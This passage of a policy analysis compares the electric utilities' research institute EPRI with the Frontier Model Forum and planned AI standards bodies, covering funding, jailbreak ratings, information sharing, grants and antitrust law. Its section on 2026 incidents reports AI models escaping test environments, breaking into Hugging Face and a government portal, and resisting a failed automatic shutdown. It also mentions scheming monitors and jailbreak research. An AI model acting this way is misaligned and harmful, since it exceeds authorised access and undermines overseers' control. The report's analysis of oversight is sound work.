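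EPRI promised to publish an anonymised summary of the public comments, which would show the objections but not how many of the favourable comments came from utilities. It is unclear whether EPRI has published a final version of the method.

### Which charges hold up

The evidence of influence is uneven across the four points.

| Point of influence | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | How well supported |
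|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Emphasis on cheaper controls and the cost of climate policy | The Six Cities Study | Fairly well |
| Conduct of the work | Utilities' input into SMARTargets | Outside praise for the sulphate data; university researchers | Poorly, except for SMARTargets |
| Access to results | Late release of reviewers' comments | Publication of the Six Cities results and the lake reports | In one case |
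| Use in arguments over rules | Balzhiser's editorial; Perhac's position on the lakes | Reporting of the panel's finding on sulphur | Well |

EPRI's spending plans show how funders can influence which questions are studied without excluding any subject. In 1983 it proposed an $890 million national programme on acid rain. About $525 million, or 59 per cent, would have gone to finding cheaper ways of controlling emissions and treating lakes, $255 million to tracing pollution through the air, and $110 million to studying its effects on water and forests. Cheaper controls would have been useful to everybody, but the magazine described concern about human health as "less urgent", and the Six Cities results suggest that this was a serious misjudgement.

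The climate programme had a similar emphasis. EPRI's *Global climate change research* offered funders analysis of what proposed policies would cost and of ways to capture carbon dioxide from power plants, which are legitimate subjects but matter most to a company that hopes to keep burning coal.

There is very little evidence that EPRI falsified or distorted measurements. The sulphate data helped a National Academy panel reach a conclusion that utilities disliked, and the research on the lakes is consistent with their later recovery. For SMARTargets, it is harder to separate how the research was done from how it was used, because a method for setting targets is partly a judgement about how much a company should do.

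The case against EPRI is strongest in arguments over rules, though individual members probably did more than the institute. Ameren, a Missouri-based utility, cited earlier EPRI research in arguing that its climate targets didn't need independent verification that they were science-based. EPRI didn't answer when the Energy and Policy Institute asked about such uses of its work. EPRI can't stop a member from quoting a report selectively, but it could say publicly when a member has claimed more than the research supports.

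## The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the joint nonprofit of the leading AI developers, is much younger and smaller than EPRI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The FMF's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists one director from each of these six companies. The news items in the FMF's *Publications* record Amazon and Meta joining but no new members since.

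To join the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The FMF's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A company therefore only has to beat the best models of a year ago, and the FMF says it chose this definition to let in more of those who could contribute. An applicant also needs a documented record of safety work and a clear intention to take part. These conditions leave much to judgement, presumably that of the applicant's competitors, since each voting member appoints one director.

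Most of the Forum's directors work on policy. They include Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, and none has a title that suggests they run safety research. This makeup suits a body that writes guidance and talks to governments, though a board of researchers might choose different questions to work on.

The FMF's first tax return, which Siviq republishes, covers July 2023 to June 2024. The FMF received $2 million in dues and spent $1.03 million, including about $402,000 on pay, $202,000 on lawyers and $165,000 on advertising. It hired its executive director, Chris Meserole, in October 2023 and its second employee the following March. If the four founders paid equally, each paid $500,000. Six members at that rate would pay $3 million, which matches the revenue in the annual report for fiscal 2025. EPRI's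 revenue is about 170 times that amount.

The return also reports that the FMF had no independent audit and no whistleblower policy. The FMF was still writing its basic policies that year, so both may have changed since. The return lists four of the five voting board members as independent even though they worked for the companies that funded the FMF, because on this tax form the word mainly means that the FMF doesn't pay them.

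EPRI has the tax status of a scientific charity, while the FMF falls under section 501(c)(6), the category for business associations. Such associations may lobby, but the FMF says it doesn't, and on its tax return it ticked the box for groups that spend no more than $2,000 on in-house lobbying. It submits comments when federal agencies request them, including one on the government's AI Action Plan in March 2025, and it testified at a House subcommittee hearing on AI security on 4 June 2026. Both activities let the six companies present joint views on policy without pressing for a vote.

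### Guidance and a shared scale

By the end of July 2026, the FMF had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. Much of this work concerns frontier AI frameworks, documents in which a developer states which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards it would then apply. The technical reports cover how to test for those capabilities, where to set thresholds, how to reduce the risk and how to use outside assessors. The fifth, from February 2026, applies frameworks to advanced cyber risks. The FMF's website now lists five workstreams, on biology, cyberattacks, nuclear risks, the security of the models themselves, and frameworks.

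The biology workstream met every two months with experts from inside and outside the member companies. One result, in March 2025, was a brief that sorted biosafety test findings into those to make public, those to share with trusted experts and those to keep private. Another result, in May 2025, described an "emerging industry consensus" on when a model's biological capabilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards.

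A published consensus makes it harder for one company to relax its own threshold unnoticed. But six competitors are likely to agree on a threshold that none finds very burdensome. The FMF's mandates are to identify good practices, advance the science and help people share information. None of these mandates lets it require a member to follow its guidance.

The Frontier Model Forum's most concrete product so far is a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that companies may currently assess the same jailbreak differently and spend time on minor problems before dangerous ones. Assessors consider how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how widely it applies, and how easy it is to find and use. Executives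 from all six members except Meta supplied statements of support.

Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the scale to the system security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. It also reports that the FMF advises against relying on the first version during the public comment period, which ends on 21 December 2026. The FMF still has to find out whether different assessors reach similar ratings.

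The scale rates a jailbreak relative to the tools attackers already have, so a rating could fall as those tools improve, even if the jailbreak could do as much damage as before. That makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but falling ratings would not be evidence that the overall danger had fallen.

### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's member companies signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers. "Vulnerabilities" are weaknesses in a model or ways around its safeguards, such as jailbreaks. "Threats" are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. "Capabilities of concern" are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting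 autonomously.

The companies' models may share weaknesses, so when one member warns the others about a jailbreak, they can prepare before an attacker tries it on their models. The company that gives the warning can expect warnings in return.

Outsiders get less from the agreement than members do. The FMF was founded to set up sharing between industry, civil society and government, but only the member companies signed, and the FMF's description mentions no right for regulators or independent researchers to see what they report. The FMF says it hopes to refine the arrangement over time in a way that supports collaboration with others. It published a progress update on 16 February 2026 and, in May, a brief on information sharing, incident reporting and incident response.

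### The AI Safety Fund

The FMF's members also pay for outside research through the AI Safety Fund. The Decoder reported the fund's launch in October 2023, with more than $10 million from the four founding companies and four philanthropic partners: the McGovern and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The total is now $12 million, according to the annual report.

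| Round | Recipients | Amount | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, from April 2024 | 12 | $4 million | Biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities, deceptive behaviour by AI |
| Second, awarded November 2025 | 11 | Over $5.2 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents, synthetic content |

The average grant was about $400,000. The two rounds add up to roughly $9.2 million, although Meserole wrote that the fund had allocated more than $10 million. If the fund totaled $12 million, about $2.8 million would have remained after the second round, minus the cost of running the fund. The FMF plans to spend what is left on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles, and it hasn't said that the companies will add more.

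One grant helped SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, build the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions, which use original photographs, test whether a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use it. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, prepared about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial threats but will release them only after a review of whether they would spread dangerous information.

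The second round funded a wider mix of work, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research received money for monitors that detect scheming, in which AI agents covertly pursue goals their users didn't set. Morgan State University is comparing how people perform cybersecurity tasks with and without AI tools, and a University of Toronto project studies how groups of AI systems might regulate one another through sanctions. This research is useful to developers, but its findings could also embarrass them.

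It therefore matters who picks the grantees. The founders first chose an outside organisation to run the fund. The Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* said that Meridian Prime would administer it, drawing on the member companies' expertise, and that an advisory board with a range of perspectives would help guide its priorities. In April 2024 the FMF called Meridian the fund's "independent administrator".

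Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the current version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the FMF has managed the fund directly since then. An outdated copy still names Meridian Prime, but the latest event it mentions is a call for proposals that closed in January 2025.

It is less clear who chose the second group of grantees. They applied while Meridian was in charge and received their awards after the transfer, so Meridian may have done some of the reviewing. The FMF says only that they were chosen from more than 100 proposals through a "rigorous review process". It doesn't name the reviewers or say what part the advisory board played.

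An AI Safety Fund transition notice, which survives in an unofficial copy, gives the FMF's close connection to developers as a reason for the transfer. Developers know which safety problems are urgent, but the original arrangement kept some distance between the companies and the researchers who might criticise them, which the transfer removed. Unless the FMF has kept independent reviewers, applicants who want another grant now have to satisfy a body whose directors all come from the companies they study.

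### The incidents of 2026

Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI confirmed that models had escaped from test environments, in some cases reaching live systems. All four companies belong to the FMF. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code, during a security test. On 20 September an automatic shutdown failed, and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

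The FMF was working on the right subjects before most of these disclosures, publishing briefs on incident response and on security practices for AI agents in May and June. But its published mandate gives it no power to investigate a break-in or demand a company's records, and it could hardly afford many investigations on $3 million a year.

The information-sharing agreement also doesn't fit such incidents well. It defines threats as people who attack a model, but here a company's own model attacked somebody else. The closest match is model autonomy, one of the capabilities of concern. A member could report an escape under that heading, but the organisation whose system the agent entered might still not find out.

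In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made this public on 23 September, and his government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. On 10 November, the government announced plans for a law that would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly, with significant penalties for those that don't (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). It also accepted a review's recommendation to explore protections for people who report incidents and near misses. Such protections would give a company less reason to stay silent about an escape that did no damage.

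### Calls for outside evaluators and a slower pace

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to the incidents in mid-September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators have permanent access to developers, that the companies coordinate on safety standards, and that democratic and authoritarian governments also coordinate. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will embed evaluators with "employee-like access", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*.

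An evaluator who arrives shortly before a release can test the finished model, but one who works inside the company can also see how the model behaves during training and what staff do when a test goes badly. However, the developer could choose the evaluator, pay them and end the arrangement. A contract with another body would protect the evaluator better.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed Amodei's call. Musk also suggested that competing companies test one another's models before release. A rival has a strong incentive to look for faults but also some incentive to exaggerate them, and the company being tested would worry about revealing its secrets. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with the whole approach and argued that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace.

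Amodei's plan may break antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to improve their products more slowly. He asked the government for a narrow waiver. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He warned that this could look like an attempt to keep competitors out. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and improve them more slowly.

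On 29 September President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. Six companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, make an internal team responsible for those controls, have an outside party assess them, and have both the team and the assessor report to an independent committee of the board. The Center for AI Safety thought these voluntary commitments went little further than existing ones. It thought the accord's statement that the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices" might be more important.

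That sentence might serve as the waiver Amodei wanted. thezvi, in *AI #188*, reads it as permission for the companies to meet and agree on safety standards. The Center for AI Safety is more cautious, with good reason, since a voluntary accord is unlikely to stop a private lawsuit. The meetings would also address many of the same issues as the FMF, but with different participants. Nvidia and xAI signed the accord but aren't FMF members, and two FMF members, Amazon and Microsoft, didn't sign.

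### A second body

Three of the FMF's four founders, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are planning an AI standards body. They have held working-group meetings about it since July 2026, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the project on 15 September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

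The White House first considered a public-private regulator and drafted an order, according to 李's Chinese summary of the report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The idea stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

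The new body would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would support outside testing before a model's release, set rules for reporting incidents, define how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group hasn't decided whether the authority should also test models itself, since a federal centre already does some of that. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be left out of the first assessments, but could be included later if they develop a sufficiently capable model.

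Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies are modeling their planned authority on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA writes rules for American brokers and can fine or expel those who break them. Most brokers who deal with the public have to belong to it, and a federal agency supervises it. A standards authority that developers could ignore and nobody supervised would lack the features that give FINRA its force.

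Companies can also join some efforts and stay out of others.

| Arrangement | Companies | Main purpose | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMF | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Guidance, shared warnings and research grants | Operating since 2023 |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, outside assessment and regular meetings | Voluntary |
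| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Common standards, incident reporting and accredited auditors | Planned |
| Paris call for AI safety and security | Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere and six others | Some independent testing, early warnings and emergency shutdowns | Signed, with enforcement unclear |

Six governments also backed the Paris call, which dates from November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments had not signed it.

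### What outsiders make of the FMF

The plan for a second body reflects badly on the FMF, because the FMF's founders could instead have given it more money and a mandate to set standards and accredit auditors. It may be easier to set up a new organisation than to give an existing one new powers, especially if Meta, which has a seat on the FMF's board, would have objected. If so, the FMF can't go much further than its most reluctant member will allow.

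In the Chinese account by 李, one person who had taken part in the FMF's work said that such organisations don't necessarily solve the problem of governing AI, and that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new body in response to public concern. Others worried that the new authority would make it harder for some competitors, particularly developers of open models, to influence the standards.

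The FMF can partly answer the first criticism. It paid for a virology test that people outside the companies can use, and its jailbreak scale may give developers and independent security researchers a common way to compare findings. In response to the criticism about exclusion, it can cite its deliberately broad definition of a frontier model and the outside experts in its biology meetings. Those experts can advise the FMF, but the member companies appoint its directors.

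## Could AI developers pool safety research in the same way?

The FMF's income of about $3 million a year is only slightly more than the $2.5 million that EPRI planned to spend on power quality alone in 2025. EPRI grew so large because several conditions made joint research attractive to utilities, and AI developers share only some of those conditions.

| Condition | EPRI's members | AI developers |
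|---|---|---|
| Little direct rivalry | Separate territories until the 1990s | They sell to the same customers |
| Dues charged to customers | State commissions generally allowed it | No equivalent |
| A threatened federal alternative | A tax and a federal research board | Bills on audits and reporting, not research |
| Common equipment | The same alloys and valves for decades | Similar methods, but models change within months |
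| An accident at one harms all | The NRC shut down similar reactors | Only partly so |
| A regulator able to check results | The NRC, with its own analysts and legal powers | A small federal centre that relies on cooperation |

A government could create some of the missing conditions by law, but it can't do much about the rivalry.

### Rivals that still pay for research

The utilities that founded EPRI could rarely take one another's customers, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell similar products to the same businesses. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that these companies cooperate on safety in the same areas where they compete. A developer that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market.

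Nuclear plant owners are a test of this objection, because many of them now sell power in competitive wholesale markets. Constellation has no captive customers who must repay its research costs, but it still works closely with EPRI. In 2012, long after the restructuring of the 1990s, EPRI's members included the operators of every American nuclear plant. According to Utility Dive, independent power producers, which also have no territory, helped found EPRI's recent consortium on AI models for the power sector.

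So competition doesn't prevent pooled research, but it may reduce its funding. Members' contributions to EPRI fell by nearly 30 per cent in two years as competition approached, even though most companies stayed.

Reactor owners also sell an identical product at a price set by the market, so if EPRI helps one owner prevent a cracked pipe, that owner sells more power and the others lose almost nothing. An AI developer with more reliable agents, however, can win a rival's contracts.

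How much this matters depends on the research. A test of whether a model can help someone make a virus doesn't give any developer a better product to sell, so it suits a pool well. Developers have less reason to share a method for keeping an agent within its instructions, because customers will pay for agents they can trust. The break-ins of 2026 involved agents that exceeded their instructions, and each developer would presumably like to solve that problem before its rivals do.

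The developers have cooperated against outsiders. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the FMF to share information about distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another's. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports an official estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year. Because they had such a large financial incentive to cooperate, this is only weak evidence that they would share research that helped an American competitor.

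Some of these rivals also own parts of others. Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic. These ties may make joint research easier to arrange, but they also give antitrust officials another reason to worry about it.

### Which other conditions could be created

No public commission sets the price of an AI subscription, so nobody can promise developers that they will recover the dues from their customers. At EPRI's rate, the dues would be less than 0.1 per cent of revenue, which customers would hardly notice. But utilities cut their research in the 1990s to save about that much, so low dues don't guarantee that companies will pay. A tax credit like the one Congress discussed then would help, because it would reward only the companies that contributed.

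Developers face some threat of government action. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and that AI and data centres weighed heavily on more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll. But current bills don't resemble the 1971 amendment, which would have put a federal board in charge of the research itself. A company that fears a law on audits has good reason to help write auditing standards, but much less reason to pay for joint experiments.

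One of the main House bills, the FRONTIER Act, has also offered developers something they want. Its original text would have barred states from imposing new duties on them for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). OpenAI supports the framework the bill's two sponsors proposed. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, released a summary of a new version that would leave stronger state laws in force, which makes it a worse bargain for developers. To recreate the pressure of 1971, Congress would have to propose a research levy and withhold it only if the companies funded a credible institute themselves.

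An accident at one AI developer also does less harm to the others than a nuclear accident does to other utilities. After Three Mile Island, the NRC shut down every reactor of the same make. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks, but no regulator made its rivals stop, and they may have gained customers. There is some evidence, however, that government action against one developer can spread to others. Lawfare reports that after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the White House soon put similar pressure on OpenAI, although officials later lifted both restrictions.

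A liability law could give developers a stronger shared interest in safety. Reddy, in an essay on insurance and AI, describes how the Price-Anderson Act does this for reactor owners. If a major accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every other reactor owner has to contribute, so each has a financial stake in how the others run their plants. Devanney argues that this shared liability drove the industry to create INPO. That probably overstates the effect of the insurance rules, since shutdown orders and cancelled projects were also hurting utilities in 1979. Still, AI developers who had to help pay for one another's accidents would have a much stronger reason to fund research on preventing them. In return, they would probably ask for a cap on total liability like the one reactor owners have, which might leave victims of a very large accident only partly compensated.

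The comparison works better when it comes to equipment. Utilities run similar equipment, and AI developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. But a study of one AI model may be out of date within a year, whereas research on how Alloy 600 cracked stayed useful for the decades that the alloy remained in reactors. Research on how to test models should last longer, much as EPRI's inspection centre remained useful while plants replaced their steam generators.

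Another advantage utilities had as sponsors was that they bought their reactors from other companies. A finding that a manufacturer had chosen the wrong steel was unwelcome at first, but utilities could act on it and complain to the manufacturer. AI developers design the models they sell, so the same kind of finding would embarrass the companies that funded the research.

A joint AI body's results would also be harder to check. The NRC can run EPRI's accident program itself and order a plant to shut down. According to aicentral, the Commerce Department's testing body has completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, but developers give it access voluntarily. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says that industry insiders doubt the testing body has enough money or technical expertise. Some of those insiders may simply prefer a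 body of their own. Australia's planned regulator might do better, since it would have enforcement powers and could draw on the technical expertise of the country's AI Safety Institute.

### What a joint body would need to see

EPRI's members gave it material to study. Its database of steam generator tubes grew to more than 1,600 because plants cut out damaged tubes and sent them to laboratories. A joint AI body with plenty of money but no access to comparable material from its members could do only part of the work.

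| What the body can use | What researchers could do with it | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Openly released models | Examine and retrain them, and try out safeguards | Parts from a retired plant |
| A closed model's ordinary interface | Test its answers and try jailbreaks | Readings from a plant's instruments |
| A closed model's weights | Look inside for the cause of a fault | A tube cut from a working plant |
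| Training records | Find out when a behaviour appeared and what preceded it | Manufacturing and water chemistry records |
| Incident data | Look for faults that several companies share | Licensee Event Reports |

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. Using only these open models, a joint body could study how models represent false statements, train a model to misbehave, and test whether a monitoring method catches it. It could publish everything, and anyone could repeat the experiments. This would be a respectable research programme, and the body could start it without any developer's permission.

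The main drawback of waiting for open models is delay. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute found that open models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. If a study takes six months, a body that waited for an open model would publish ten to thirteen months after a closed model first had the same capability. That delay hardly matters for a slow problem in basic science, but it could make research on a new kind of cyberattack almost useless.

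Researchers also can't learn what happened inside a particular company by studying open models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that about 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were running an internal OpenAI research model. Outsiders couldn't have tested that model beforehand, even through an ordinary interface. To find out why it behaved that way, researchers would need the model itself, the tasks it had trained on and the logs from the test.

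Developers have good reasons to restrict access to their model weights and training records. Every extra copy of the weights is another chance for somebody to steal them, and training records contain a company's most valuable methods. Researchers could reduce the risk by working on the developer's own computers. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators who would work this way.

But an evaluator inside one company sees only that company. EPRI's work on cracking was valuable largely because EPRI could compare plants. A joint body could get some of that benefit by designing one experiment, having each developer run it on its own models, and collecting the results in a common form. It would also need the right to repeat some of the tests itself, because otherwise a company could report only its better results. Incident data would be simpler to share. The joint body could start with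 short reports that leave out commercial secrets, provided they included near misses and escapes that did no damage.

### What EPRI's rate would raise

The sums involved are easier to judge as a share of revenue. Americans buy roughly 4 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year at an average of about 13 cents, which comes to $520 billion. Utilities paid EPRI over $238 million in dues for 2024, so the rate is

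$238 million ÷ $520 billion = 0.046 per cent,

or about 46 cents for every $1,000 that customers pay.

Revenue figures for AI developers are much less reliable. Press reports by August 2026 implied that OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in more than $100 billion a year, but those figures extrapolate from recent sales and partly depend on unnamed sources. The table applies EPRI's current rate and three alternatives to a round $100 billion, so the results are easy to adjust. The two historical rates are based on approximate figures of $200 billion for electricity revenue in 1994 and 1.8 cents per kilowatt-hour for the average price in 1971.

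| Basis | Share of electricity revenue | Yield on $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities' dues to EPRI, 2024 | 0.046% | $46 million |
| All of EPRI's revenue, 2025 | 0.1% | About $100 million |
| Members' contributions to EPRI, 1994 | 0.2% | About $200 million |
| The tax proposed in 1971 | 0.8% | About $830 million |

Even the lowest of these is about 15 times the FMF's annual income of $3 million. The AI Safety Fund's $12 million, spread over about three years, would narrow the gap a little by adding $4 million a year, though some of that came from foundations. At EPRI's current rate, an industry with revenue of about $6.5 billion would contribute as much as the FMF receives.

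Several of the inputs could be wrong. The dues figure comes from a critic of EPRI and may include foreign utilities, in which case the American rate is lower. It may also leave out supplemental projects, in which case the rate is higher. If AI revenue were half as large, the lowest figure would fall to $23 million, still more than seven times what the FMF receives. On the other hand, the calculation excludes Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, because there is no agreed way to separate their frontier AI revenue from the rest. Their total revenue is well over $1 trillion a year, and 0.046 per cent of $1 trillion is $460 million.

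This comparison doesn't show how much joint research AI developers should fund. EPRI's present rate is what remained after the cuts of the 1990s, and nobody has shown that it is right even for electricity. The comparison also leaves out developers' spending on their own safety research, which is probably far more than they give the FMF.

At the average size of an AI Safety Fund grant, $46 million would pay for about 115 projects a year. It wouldn't be enough for a joint body to train its own frontier models. The body would have to borrow models and computing time from its members, so access to these would be at least as important as dues.

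### The carmakers' joint research on smog

Joint research can also help an industry avoid improving its products. In 1953, American carmakers agreed to study exhaust pollution and its control together. Time reported that the federal government encouraged them, but in 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of "hindering and delaying" the technology. According to the court's summary, reproduced by vLex, the government accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on them.

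The companies said they had cooperated to speed up progress. The Pop History Dig observes that few advances had reached new cars in those sixteen years, which makes their defence hard to believe. The two sides settled after eight months of negotiation, so no court decided who was right.

The carmakers had a financial reason to slow research they were paying for. Once one of them had proved that a cheap and effective device could be built, officials could have required it on every car, and all the companies would have had to bear the cost. Sharing every invention also removed much of the reward for being first.

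The settlement, a consent decree, barred the companies from exchanging confidential information about emission controls. It also barred them from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The decree required a company to file certain agreements with the head of the Antitrust Division, including any that restricted publicity about the research, according to the decree text from the U.S. Department of Justice.

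EPRI's research on reactor metal carries little of this risk, since an owner who learns about a crack early can save the plant. Its research on acid rain put utilities in a position closer to the carmakers', because a cheap way to remove sulphur could have led to a requirement to install it. Much AI safety research probably falls between the two. Developers want agents that follow instructions, but a safeguard that slows a model or makes it refuse more requests reduces their sales. If one company showed that such a safeguard was practical, legislators might require it of everyone.

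A joint AI body could guard against this by publishing its results promptly and leaving every member free to do its own research and adopt stricter safeguards. The FMF's joint comments to federal agencies deserve some caution for the same reason. When six companies agree on what to tell a regulator, it is harder for the regulator to learn that one of them could do better. American law does generally allow competitors to lobby together, and the carmakers' decree bound only the carmakers.

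### What the law allows now

Congress later reduced the antitrust risk of joint research. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 requires courts to weigh a research venture's benefits against any harm to competition, a test known as the rule of reason, instead of condemning it automatically. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, a private plaintiff who wins can recover only the actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount. The Mercatus Center cites the law, which Congress has since extended to joint production, in arguing that courts should ordinarily judge joint AI safety testing by the rule of reason.

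An institute like EPRI, with written contracts and planned studies, would fit this law fairly well, but a quick warning from one company's engineers to another's might not. Just Security argues that the notification process seldom suits fast-moving work without a formal contract, and that official reviews of a proposed collaboration often take months. Holland & Knight thinks existing safe harbours only partly protect agreements to slow AI development, which courts could treat as agreements to restrict output.

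*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) concluded that AI companies could lawfully work together if they had the right antitrust procedures. It also cites a case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that competing on price was unsafe, so companies can't justify every restriction on competition by calling it a safety measure.

Developers' lawyers have become more cautious since late 2024, when the two antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration. Meserole, the FMF's executive director, testified that its members had taken a conservative approach even to discussing how to detect distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. If fear of antitrust law stopped them from discussing a problem they all stood to gain from solving, it could easily stop less profitable cooperation. However, this account comes from a Just Security article by people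 who helped develop a proposal for an exemption.

Current and former officials mostly think no antitrust exemption is needed. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, as saying that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, also said his company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

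Amodei's request for a waiver doesn't necessarily contradict Lehane, because Amodei also wants to slow the pace of development. Lawfare calls a coordinated pause the form of collaboration most likely to raise antitrust concerns. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver. A research pool that admitted smaller companies and published its findings would address much of his objection, unlike a private agreement on release dates.

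A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would protect both kinds of cooperation. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information or help one another with six types of risk, including weapons development, theft of models and loss of human control. They could also agree to delay a model if they first told the head of the Antitrust Division the risk involved and the extent of the restriction. A company that claimed the antitrust exemption would have to prove it had acted in good faith, and the government could still seek an injunction if the agreement was likely to increase the risks overall.

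The bill is better suited to warnings than to research. It protects only work done for the "exclusive purpose" of security, with at most an insubstantial part done for anything else. A study that made agents both safer and easier to sell might not qualify, and would be better covered by the 1984 law. The bill would also keep notices of joint delays secret. Public notices might reveal a weakness to attackers, but secrecy would prevent outsiders from asking whether the delay mainly protected a market. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill.

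### A joint institute with government money

In 1980 the carmakers began to fund research under a very different arrangement, through the Health Effects Institute in Boston. The institute gets about half of its core budget from the Environmental Protection Agency and half from makers of vehicles and engines. The sponsors can comment on its plans, but a committee of outside scientists chooses and oversees the studies. A second committee, which has no part in choosing the studies, reviews the results. The institute publishes the findings with this review and doesn't recommend regulations.

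The dispute over the Six Cities Study's confidential health records showed how useful such a body can be. The institute appointed an independent team to examine the records in confidence, and in 2000 the team broadly confirmed the original results. Neither an industry laboratory nor the federal agency could have settled the dispute as well, because each had a stake in the answer.

AI has the same problem with secret evidence, because a developer may base its claim that a model is safe on training records it can't release. An institute with two kinds of sponsor could send its own scientists to examine the records, keep the records confidential and publish the conclusion. Of the designs considered here, this one best addresses the weaknesses in EPRI's record, since the funders would neither choose the questions nor review the results.

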